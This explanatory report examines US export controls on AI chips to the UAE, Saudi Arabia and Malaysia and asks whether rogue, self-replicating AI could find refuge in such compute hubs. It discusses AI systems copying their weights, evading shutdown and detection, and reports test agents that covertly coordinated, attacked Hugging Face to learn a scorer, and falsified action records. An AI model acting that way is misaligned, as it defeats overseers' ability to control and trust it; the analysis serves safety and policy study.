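# Gulf and Southeast Asian compute hubs under conditional US chip deals, and whether rogue AI could find refuge there

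## What a rogue AI would need from a host country, and how US chip licenses work

A compute hub is a country with large data-center capacity that runs mostly on imported chips and serves mostly foreign customers. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia are each building such capacity. All three depend on American designers, above all Nvidia, for their AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. That dependence gives the US government a say in who may buy the chips and what buyers must promise, and Washington has changed the terms several times since January 2025. Its main concern has been China, because a Chinese company that cannot import the best American chips may still be able to use them in another country.

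AI safety researchers have a separate reason to care about these data centers. Some of them think an AI system could come to copy itself, pay for its own computing and keep running with no human in control. A population of such rogue AIs could find refuge in a country where nobody notices the copies or nobody will switch them off. That could be a country with plentiful compute and a government that partly cooperates with Washington. It could also be a hostile state, under broad US sanctions or an arms embargo, that has few chips but would refuse to help Washington. The question is which would better protect the AIs from shutdown.

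A government that refuses outside demands is only one of the things a rogue AI would need from a host country, but it is the only one considered when a hostile state seems like the obvious host.

### The rogue replication argument

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a threat model called "rogue replication" in November 2024. In a later report on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR defined the threat as AI systems that can acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and evade attempts to shut them down. METR treats this as one of two precursors to an AI takeover. The other is AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold. If AI systems can do neither, METR thinks the overall risk of takeover is probably low, though it acknowledges there may be paths it has not covered.

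A rogue AI would first have to get away from its developer. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, lists three ways this could happen: the model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outside computers, someone steals the model, or the model schemes against the people overseeing it.

After that, the AI needs an income and somewhere to run. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, a May 2024 post written at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, describes how it could spread. If a chip rents for $1 an hour, an AI that consistently earns more than that on the chip can rent a second one and run another copy of itself, and the copies multiply. It predicts that the number of copies will level off at some point, but if they can also adapt, it gives a 60% probability of an irreversible process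 and a gradual loss of control.

The reason for pessimism is selection. AI copies that hide better or earn more money will leave more copies, whatever their developer wanted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, describes the end state as AI systems optimized for survival and spread and no longer guided by human values.

Where the copies run matters most at the last step, when someone tries to shut them down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a population of agents that outlives its original task, runs across many parties' systems, and can't be shut down entirely by any single party. A developer can cut off its own servers, but if copies are running in a data center that someone else controls in another country, it has to ask that operator or government to act.

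### Could anyone lock down rented compute?

The Paris post drew a blunt reply from a commenter on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The commenter argued that rogue copies would live at the fringes of society and have to fend off constant attempts to find them. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading AI companies improve their models, with far less compute. If they spent large sums, they would have to fool the police too. The commenter conceded that a superintelligence could manage all this, but for models of roughly human ability, the threat seemed overrated compared with the millions of AI systems that people would deploy on purpose, some of them for very sensitive work. The commenter added that researchers first adopted autonomous replication as a benchmark because it was easy to measure and roughly tracked other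 dangers, and that people only later began to treat it as a threat in its own right.

The argument then narrowed to the rental market. One side argued that crime is hard to stop but paying for compute is relatively easy to stop, and that a bigger rogue workforce would also be more visible. The other side pointed out that in 2024 large numbers of untracked chips were already in private hands, and many sellers barely checked their customers. One participant had rented 24 Nvidia H100 chips the week before without any identity check. Even if the United States and its allies tightened checks in their own markets, a rogue AI could still rent chips in countries that kept laxer standards, perhaps to attract business that the stricter ones had driven away.

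That last point is where host countries enter the debate, and it does not require a hostile one. A lax one would do.

The people who thought a lockdown would fail claimed only that completely eliminating rogue AIs would be hard, as it has been with insurgencies and hacker networks. They did not expect rogue AIs to hold even 5% of the world's AI chips, and they thought the AIs' position would worsen over time as governments and companies handled newer chips with more care.

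Participants guessed that the weights of a large model might take up 5 terabytes when compressed, which would fit on 8 to 12 servers with eight H100s each, or 64 to 96 chips. At the Paris post's illustrative price of $1 per chip-hour, 96 chips would cost about $840,000 a year. That is a very small expense for a mid-sized company, though a large one for a petty criminal. One set of weights on those chips can serve many agents at once.

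So the two sides were partly answering different questions. The sceptic asked whether rogue AIs could matter, which would mean keeping up with the leading companies, and that takes data centers full of chips. The others asked whether rogue AIs could survive, and a hundred chips might be enough for that. A country could therefore be a good refuge for a rogue AI trying to survive but useless to one trying to keep up with the leading companies.

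### What changed in 2026

In late 2025 METR still judged rogue replication unlikely in the near term. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a "time horizon" of about 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning it succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR's worst-case extrapolation of the trend was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought even a 20-hour horizon would fall short of what rogue replication requires.

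METR's other reasons were about reliability. A rogue AI would face fraud teams and law enforcement, and would have to carry out long, complicated operations without mistakes. Agents of the time did much worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. The same systems that solved hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR did not list a shortage of chips to rent among these reasons. Its reassurance rested on what AI could not yet do, so it weakens as AI becomes more capable.

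METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures. It expected that to change substantially in the coming months. The companies had some leverage over the exercise, since any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its private information. If that biased the findings, it probably made them more reassuring.

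A rogue deployment inside an AI company needs less than a rogue population abroad. It runs on the company's own chips at the company's expense, so it doesn't need an income or an outside host. The finding is therefore relevant to whether an AI could escape from its developer, but it is little evidence of whether the AI could sustain itself afterward.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. The test involved tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate, and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how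 the test's automated scorer worked.

Without human direction, some of the agents handed out assignments, others delegated parts of those assignments, and some ran experiments that put their own task at risk because the result would help the group. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents also falsified part of the record of their actions, though always on a small scale.

Hundreds of agents cooperated for days on a shared project, which makes the sceptical picture from 2024, of isolated fugitives struggling to survive, less plausible. But these agents ran on OpenAI's computers and never had to support themselves, and their activity dropped after many of the runs ended on July 12. Nobody has yet seen a rogue population pay for its own computing, which is the stage at which the choice of country would start to matter.

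### Four things a refuge must supply

A rogue AI seeking refuge would need enough chips, a way to obtain them, a low chance of detection, and a host country that would not or could not act once told the AI was there.

The number of chips a rogue AI population needs depends on what it is trying to do. On the figures above, about a hundred would keep one large model running, and a smaller model would need fewer. Growing, or keeping pace with companies that run their models on whole campuses of the newest hardware, would take many more. Almost any country could meet the lower requirement, but most could not meet the higher one.

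A country can also have many chips and still be a poor place for a rogue AI to get computing power, if few of those chips are for rent. A ministry's cluster or a company's private training site does not take outside customers. Rental providers sell computing time to strangers and have payment systems that work across borders. Theft and intrusion are possible in principle, but the machines' owner may notice.

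Detecting a rogue AI population depends on what each party can see. The building's owner sees power use and network traffic. The cloud company renting out the servers knows who pays for them and perhaps some of what they run. A chip supplier knows where it shipped the hardware. A regulator knows what the law requires the others to report, but the law may not require them to report anything. Because none of these parties sees everything, a rogue population could go unnoticed without much effort to hide. A larger population would be easier to detect because more copies leave more traces. The falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case are a reason not to rely too heavily on records an agent can access, although those agents were tampering inside a test environment, not a commercial data center.

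People tend to have the last requirement in mind when they name a hostile state. A government that rejects American requests on principle would meet it, at least until the rogue AI became a problem for that government too. But a friendly government could also meet it if it has no law that lets it order a shutdown, has no one who can find the right servers, or doubts the evidence. A government with doubts can delay for weeks without refusing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a "robot insurgency" gives some support for taking such doubts seriously. Participants played a committee of the US National Security Council after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and proper attribution emerged as a key need for shaping the international response.

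These requirements conflict, in large part because of US export controls. The places with the most chips tend to have the most to lose from a quarrel with the country that supplies them, and those that would risk the least have trouble getting chips at all.

### How US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. An export license is permission from BIS for a particular shipment or buyer. Most US exports don't need one. Whether an AI chip needs one depends on how powerful it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

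For power, the rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = (peak operations per second ÷ 1 trillion) × bit length of the operation

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and a chip with several modes is rated by its highest result. Nvidia's older A100, for example, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H100 reaches about 989 trillion, for a TPP of roughly 15,800. Multiplying by bit length keeps the comparison fair, because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second when each one uses half as many bits.

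According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a chip falls into the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, which the A100 just exceeds. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls into this class if its "performance density", TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a designer could split a powerful chip into smaller ones, each under the limit, and the buyer could combine them in a server.

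BIS sorts destination countries into Country Groups. A:5 is the most favored. D:4 covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and the 2023 chip rules applied to Saudi Arabia and the UAE because they were in this group. D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, D:5 included 22 countries as of January 2025, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also included Haiti, Lebanon and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which are not usually thought of as pariah states. Malaysia was in none of the groups that triggered a chip license requirement, so BIS had to name it separately when it extended the requirement to five more countries in November 2026.

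US law can apply to these chips even though factories in Taiwan make most of them. Under foreign direct product rules, US export controls can cover a chip made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS can aim such a rule at particular companies by adding them to its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that face special license requirements. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes how BIS listed two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, then needed a BIS license to send such chips to any of them. US controls still apply after the first sale. A buyer in one foreign country may need its own license to send a chip on to another country, and if a licensed chip ends up with a forbidden user,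 that is called diversion.

### Who is using the chip

The hardest part of the system to enforce concerns the end user, the party that runs work on the chips. The end user may be neither the building's owner nor the company that signed the lease.

Since November 2023, BIS has required a license to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company operates. The requirement therefore covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur. BIS restated it in May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), because the industry was confused. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the confusion to May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI diffusion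 rule, a January 2025 scheme of tiered limits on chip exports. The announcement left companies unsure which older requirements still applied.

Remote access complicates this because a customer who rents computing time over a network never takes possession of a chip, and for years the rules dealt mainly with who received the hardware. A Chinese firm that could not buy a server for its Malaysian office might rent one nearby. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centers in third countries. Advanced chips now need a license if they are for a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

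To comply with rules like these, a data center needs know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it runs. BIS can make these checks a condition of a license, as it did in a January 2026 rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026). Under that rule, the recipient must use rigorous checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, and an outside laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States. At least on paper, a license with such conditions imposes continuing obligations after BIS grants it.

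These rules aren't aimed at rogue AI. They sort customers by nationality and by whether their names are on a list, and a rogue AI population has no headquarters or parent company. A provider could follow every rule about Chinese customers and still rent to a rogue AI. The checks might still help, because a provider that has to identify the people behind every account has at least a chance of noticing an account with nobody behind it. A provider with no such duty has little reason to look. In judging whether a country could be a refuge, it therefore matters less whether its chips came with a license than whether the license or local law requires someone to find out who is using them.

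### From chips to megawatts

Governments announce data centers in megawatts, while BIS licenses chips, so comparing countries requires converting between the two. A convenient reference point is the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, which approved G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or the equivalent.

A data center of about 100 megawatts would hold 35,000 GB300s, or roughly 2.9 kilowatts per chip. That is much more than the chip itself draws, because it includes a share of the power for cooling, networking, storage and ordinary processors.

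Two published estimates are slightly lower. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* calculates that a 400-megawatt site could hold at most 2,154 racks of the GB200, the GB300's predecessor, with 72 chips in each. That is about 155,000 chips at 2.6 kilowatts each. AIgazine's *xAI Data Center Needs 1GW of Power* puts about 110,000 GB300-class chips at around 300 megawatts, or 2.7 kilowatts each. At those rates, 35,000 chips would need between 90 and 96 megawatts, so the round figure of 100 leaves a little room for spare capacity. That figure is accurate enough for comparing countries but not for auditing a building. Older chips draw less power each, so a megawatt can run more H100s than GB300s, but the H100s provide less total computing capacity.

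At this rate, one megawatt supports about 350 GB300s, and a gigawatt about 350,000. The forum estimates that one large model needs at most 96 H100s. The same number of GB300s would draw under 300 kilowatts, or about 0.3% of a 100-megawatt site, and fewer would be needed because each has several times the memory of an H100.

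## The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 and the gap left by its withdrawal

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, would have limited how many advanced AI chips most of the world could buy. BIS released it a week before President Biden left office and gave companies until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026.

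The caps therefore never stopped a shipment. But the rule spelled out what a foreign data center would have to do to get chips in bulk, and some of those requirements would have made it harder for a rogue AI to run there unnoticed. Its withdrawal also left the Gulf states and Malaysia under very different rules for eighteen months.

### Three tiers of countries

Earlier chip controls applied to listed countries. The new regulations from BIS (2025) required companies to get a license to send the most tightly controlled class of chips to any country. BIS then eased that requirement for some destinations.

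The top tier consisted of 18 allies: 12 in Western Europe, plus Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. A company headquartered in one of these countries or the United States could install any number of chips in any of them without a license, once it had certified how it would use the chips. The bottom tier was Macau and the D:5 group of arms-embargoed countries. By default, BIS would refuse any application from these places, or from a company headquartered in one of them, even if the chips were for use elsewhere.

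Every other country, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, was in the middle tier. BIS would normally approve sales to a country in this tier until that country reached its cap, and refuse them after that.

Buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia already needed licenses, so the main change for them was the cap. The diffusion rule would also have required licenses for Malaysian companies with no Chinese parent, which had not needed them before.

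### Caps and exemptions

BIS set the middle-tier cap at 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Chips shipped before 2025 did not count. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), such agreements would align the country's policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

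A small buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license, and these chips did not count toward the country's cap. BIS counted purchases by the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not get a larger allowance by setting up subsidiaries. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit and would not pass the chips to a forbidden user, and the exporter had to notify BIS before any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to fall under this exemption.

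BIS would not have counted chips imported under individual buyers' allowances toward the country cap, so the cap would have limited imports much less than it appears to. Thirty buyers using their full allowances could have brought in 51,000 H100s in a year, more than the whole three-year cap.

### Validated end users

Larger buyers could avoid the country cap by becoming "validated end users", companies that BIS had vetted in advance. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for universal status, which let them build in most of the world. They could put no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside these 19 countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. For the largest cloud companies, the White House thought 7% would probably amount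 to hundreds of thousands of chips.

A company from a middle-tier country, such as G42 or Humain, could apply for national status, which covered one country at a time. Its own government first needed an arrangement with Washington. The company's allowance would then rise every quarter, from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to about 5 billion in 2027, equivalent to 320,000 H100s. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that these allowances were separate from the country's cap and that the owner of the chips should apply, even if someone else owned the building. Anyone else who operated the chips needed their own authorization.

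In return, validated end users had to make sure their data centers met FedRAMP High, the US government's security baseline for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Operators also had to vet staff, keep usage logs, guard against tampering and let BIS inspect their records and facilities.

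Validated end users had to report their chips to BIS twice a year, site by site. Those with national status also had to file a list of current customers and show they could verify that the chips were still in the right country. BIS suggested doing this by measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby.

### The control on model weights

The rule would also have required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. According to Perkins Coie, this applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS would have refused these licenses by default if the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and the 18 allies.

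An American company could still run such a model in Abu Dhabi or Johor without a license if it stored the weights in a facility that met the main security standards. The company had to keep the weights on machines it did not share with other organizations, and limit the outbound data rate of every connection to them. If that limit was high enough to let somebody extract the weights within six months, only a narrow, reviewed interface could use the connection. For a 5-terabyte model, the size that participants in the forum debate guessed, the threshold is about 320 kilobytes per second.

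The control did not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than would be needed to match the best open model. As open models improved, BIS would have controlled fewer closed ones.

### The cap in megawatts

Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. A cluster of 50,000 H100s would therefore need about 70 megawatts, including a small allowance for cooling.

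But BIS set the cap in TPP, so newer chips would have used it up with less electricity. A GB300 can do about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 60,000. A country could have bought only about 13,200 GB300s under the cap. At 350 chips per megawatt, those chips would need 38 megawatts.

| Allowance or approval | TPP | In H100s | In GB300s | Power with GB300s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
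| Small buyer, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 450 | 1.3 MW |
| Middle-tier country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 13,200 | 38 MW |
| The same, with a government agreement | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 26,300 | 75 MW |
| Company with national status, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 84,400 | 240 MW |
| Commerce's later approval for G42 or Humain | 2.1 billion | 133,000 | 35,000 | 100 MW |

The later approvals for G42 and Humain would each have been more than two and a half times the country cap, and a government agreement would not have raised the cap enough to cover either one. Each company would have needed national status to receive its 35,000 chips, and under the quarterly schedule it could not have held all of them before the second quarter of 2026.

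The capacity these countries plan to build would have exceeded the cap by even more. The campus that the American and Emirati governments announced for Abu Dhabi in May 2025 is meant to reach 5 gigawatts, about 130 times the power needed to run the chips allowed under the basic cap. Developers in Saudi Arabia and Malaysia are also planning gigawatts of capacity, though not all of it is for AI chips. American cloud companies with universal status could have filled part of these sites from their own allowances, but local companies could not have come close to the planned scale, at least before 2028.

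### The arguments over withdrawal

In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Trump administration's BIS argued that the rule's new requirements would have burdened companies and stifled American innovation, and that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". In another statement, quoted in the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. Industry and foreign governments had also protested, according to Morrison Foerster.

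When the Biden administration issued the rule, the White House argued that the United States must not "offshore this critical technology", and that the rule would hinder smuggling, close loopholes and raise security standards without affecting most buyers. BIS warned that advanced models could help malicious actors build weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance. It also said the three-year schedule of allowances would benefit industry by letting companies know in advance how much they could ship.

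The complaint about second-tier status is hard to dispute, because the list of 18 left out NATO members such as Poland and Portugal and close partners such as Israel and Singapore. The complaint about burden is weaker for small buyers, who faced little more than a certification. It is stronger for companies building large data centers abroad, which would have had to pass audits, count chips and ask BIS before training their most advanced models in a middle-tier country.

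The withdrawal clearly made access to chips less predictable. A company planning a campus in the Gulf no longer had a published limit on chips, or a published standard it could meet to get more, so it had to negotiate. Jenner & Block pointed out at the time that the concerns behind the rule remained.

### From announcement to removal

After the May 2025 announcement, exporters still needed a license to send advanced chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, because that requirement predated the diffusion rule. But the caps were gone, along with the standard route to validated status. BIS could approve any number of chips, on whatever conditions it could negotiate. The UAE later moved from individual licenses to a list of approved buyers.

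The license requirement for ordinary buyers in Malaysia lapsed before anyone had to comply with it. A Malaysian-owned company could keep importing unlimited numbers of advanced chips without a BIS license, as long as they were not for a prohibited user or use. On the day it announced the rule's withdrawal, BIS also issued guidance on diversion and on the use of American chips to train Chinese models. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export risks, interpreted this as a narrower focus on China's access.

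BIS did not issue the promised replacement. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule for White House review on February 26, 2026, and had withdrawn it by mid-March. According to the government's regulatory agenda, it would have removed parts of the diffusion rule and set up a more streamlined framework for exporting AI technology.

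Meanwhile, the old rule was still law. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement counted as a rule that Congress was entitled to review. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on May 12, concluded that the blanket decision not to enforce the diffusion rule did count, so the Commerce Department had to submit it to Congress. The planned repeal did not count yet because Commerce had not carried it out. Commerce acknowledged that the diffusion rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished writing new regulations. The law firm Pillsbury judged that companies had to weigh the risks and make their own decisions about compliance.

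The unenforced rule also caused the confusion over Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. For the most powerful chips, it had moved the November 2023 license requirement for those subsidiaries into the same paragraph as the new worldwide requirement, so companies could not tell whether BIS had stopped enforcing both or only the new one.

On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that the older requirement still applied. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a license to import chips that a locally owned company could import without one. BIS added that, "until further notice", legitimate data center operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

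In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, said there was no plan for a like-for-like replacement. BIS formally removed the diffusion rule on November 19, through a rule that also restricted remote access and extended license requirements to Malaysia and four other countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule abolished the control on AI model weights and several license exceptions. BIS kept the worldwide reach of its rule on chips made abroad with American technology, as well as an exception for chip manufacturing.

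### What would have hindered a rogue AI

BIS wrote the diffusion rule with human adversaries in mind, and much of the vetting concerned China. Validated end users had to disclose Chinese investors, remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains, and screen staff for past work with the Chinese government or military. These requirements would not have hindered a rogue AI population with no Chinese connections.

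The restriction on training would have been no obstacle to a rogue AI either. Validated end users needed permission to train the most advanced closed models in middle-tier countries, but BIS expressly let them rent out chips for inference (running an existing model), which is mostly what a rogue AI would need.

The caps would have limited a rogue AI population's growth more than its survival. A hundred or so H100s might keep one large model running, and a single small buyer could have imported about 1,700 a year without a license. If that buyer rented out its chips, BIS would have known roughly how many it had but nothing about its customers. A rogue population trying to keep pace with leading AI companies would have had a harder time, because the largest clusters would probably have belonged to validated end users, who had to monitor use of their machines.

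Those monitoring duties were the part of the rule most useful against a rogue AI. Usage logs could help an investigator reconstruct what a suspicious account did, provided the AI could not alter them. The customer lists might have let BIS notice the same obscure company renting from several providers. But only holders of national status had to file them, and a name on a list would not prove that a person was behind it.

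BIS would also have had some leverage over a reluctant host. If either government ended the arrangement between them, BIS could revoke the national status of every company that depended on it. The guidelines did not require an operator to shut down a customer at Washington's request, but a government that protected a rogue AI would have risked its supply of chips.

The weight control would have worked mainly by limiting where valuable models were stored. The closed models it covered could have been stored in Abu Dhabi or Johor only if an American or allied company kept them in a secured facility, or if BIS made an exception. The slow, closely monitored connections at these facilities would have hindered a thief and a model trying to copy itself in much the same way. A license requirement alone would do little against an AI that was already breaking the law. The control would not have covered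 a rogue population running on an open-weight model.

The main security standards were not due to apply until January 15, 2026, eight months after BIS stopped enforcing the rule, so there is no record of how well they would have worked. Washington could still make similar safeguards a condition of each license in the Gulf. It could not do so for most buyers in Malaysia until November 2026, because they did not need licenses before then.

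## The United Arab Emirates: from licensed shipments to a list of approved buyers

In the UAE, the US first used licenses to impose safeguards, then stopped requiring licenses for the biggest buyers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chips for G42, the country's leading AI company, on unpublished security conditions. In July 2026 BIS put G42 on a short list of buyers that can import AI chips without a license. Most other Emirati companies still have to apply.

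### A campus built by G42 for American tenants

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, presented the plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build it on a 10-square-mile site and operate it with several American companies, using nuclear, solar and gas power. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE, close enough for a data center there to serve them quickly.

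The campus is part of a framework between the two governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and the governments agreed to jointly improve know-your-customer checks. They reserved the campus's computing power for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centers of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

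A rogue AI would therefore probably rent from one of the cloud companies on the campus, or from one of their customers, rather than deal with the campus's owner. G42 might see only that the cloud company's servers were busy, so identifying the renter would depend mostly on the cloud company.

G42 is close to the Emirati state. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it. Its investors include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and two American companies, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024, after G42 removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. The deal gave Microsoft a board seat and the right to audit how G42 used the technology.

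The first gigawatt of the campus is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster that G42 is building with partners including OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. Construction began in 2025, and the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* puts the 2026 figure at 500 megawatts, but Reuters in September and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) in late October both gave 200. On November 17, a press release in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described those 200 megawatts as "supposed to be live this year", so the campus probably had little or nothing in service by then.

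At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). At 350 GB300s per megawatt, the first 200 megawatts would hold about 70,000 chips, and all 5 gigawatts about 1.75 million. The partnership allows up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, according to TNW. At that rate, filling the campus would take three and a half years.

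### The unpublished conditions of November 2025

For months after the announcement, G42 received no chips under the deal. In October 2025 the United States approved exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. G42 insisted its security was good enough for it to own the most advanced chips. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the Commerce Department reportedly authorized sales only after pressing the UAE to keep its investment pledges.

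The November approval covered up to 35,000 GB300s or the equivalent, the same as Humain's. That was 7% of the annual figure TNW reported, and enough to fill about half of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts. Delivery was slow. The Emirati ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE. Just Security reports that G42 had received only a first batch, of unknown size, before the rules changed in July.

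The Commerce Department made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said BIS would monitor compliance continuously. It did not publish the requirements, so outsiders don't know whether G42 had to name its customers, how often it had to report, whether American inspectors could enter the buildings, or what would happen if G42 broke the terms. Those details would largely determine whether the license made a rogue AI easier to find.

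Most public information comes from G42, which keeps the chips in what it calls its Regulated Technology Environment. In AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a company release from the time of the approval, G42 described the environment as a compliance framework approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. In a later announcement, G42 listed its main elements as physical and digital access controls, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and measures to keep regulated computing separate from the rest. G42 developed the framework with the American and Emirati governments.

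These measures resemble those BIS had planned to require of validated end users, who would also have had to pass a yearly FedRAMP High audit. G42 describes controls "aligned with" American cybersecurity standards, including the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the catalog of controls that FedRAMP draws on. A company can follow the principles of a standard without meeting every part of it, and G42 does not mention an outside assessor in its description.

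G42 also announced plans for a "common operating picture", a system that would continuously show where its American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorized. It planned to use cryptography to track how much computing its clusters did. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and environment, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build the system so that American policymakers could confirm that nobody was using its Emirati clusters in breach of export rules. He called the approach "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*.

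If the system works as G42 describes, it would be more useful against smuggling than against a rogue AI. A location check can show that a chip is still in Abu Dhabi, but not that a person is behind the account using it. The check on authorized use might catch a rogue AI if G42 or its tenants compare what each customer does with a record of what that customer is supposed to be doing. But Helberg's description concerned breaches of export rules, and an AI renting through an approved American cloud company might not breach any.

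### The rule of July 2026

BIS published the new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, in the Federal Register on July 14, 2026, four days after it took effect. The agency gave several reasons, including the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner of the United States and its help during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

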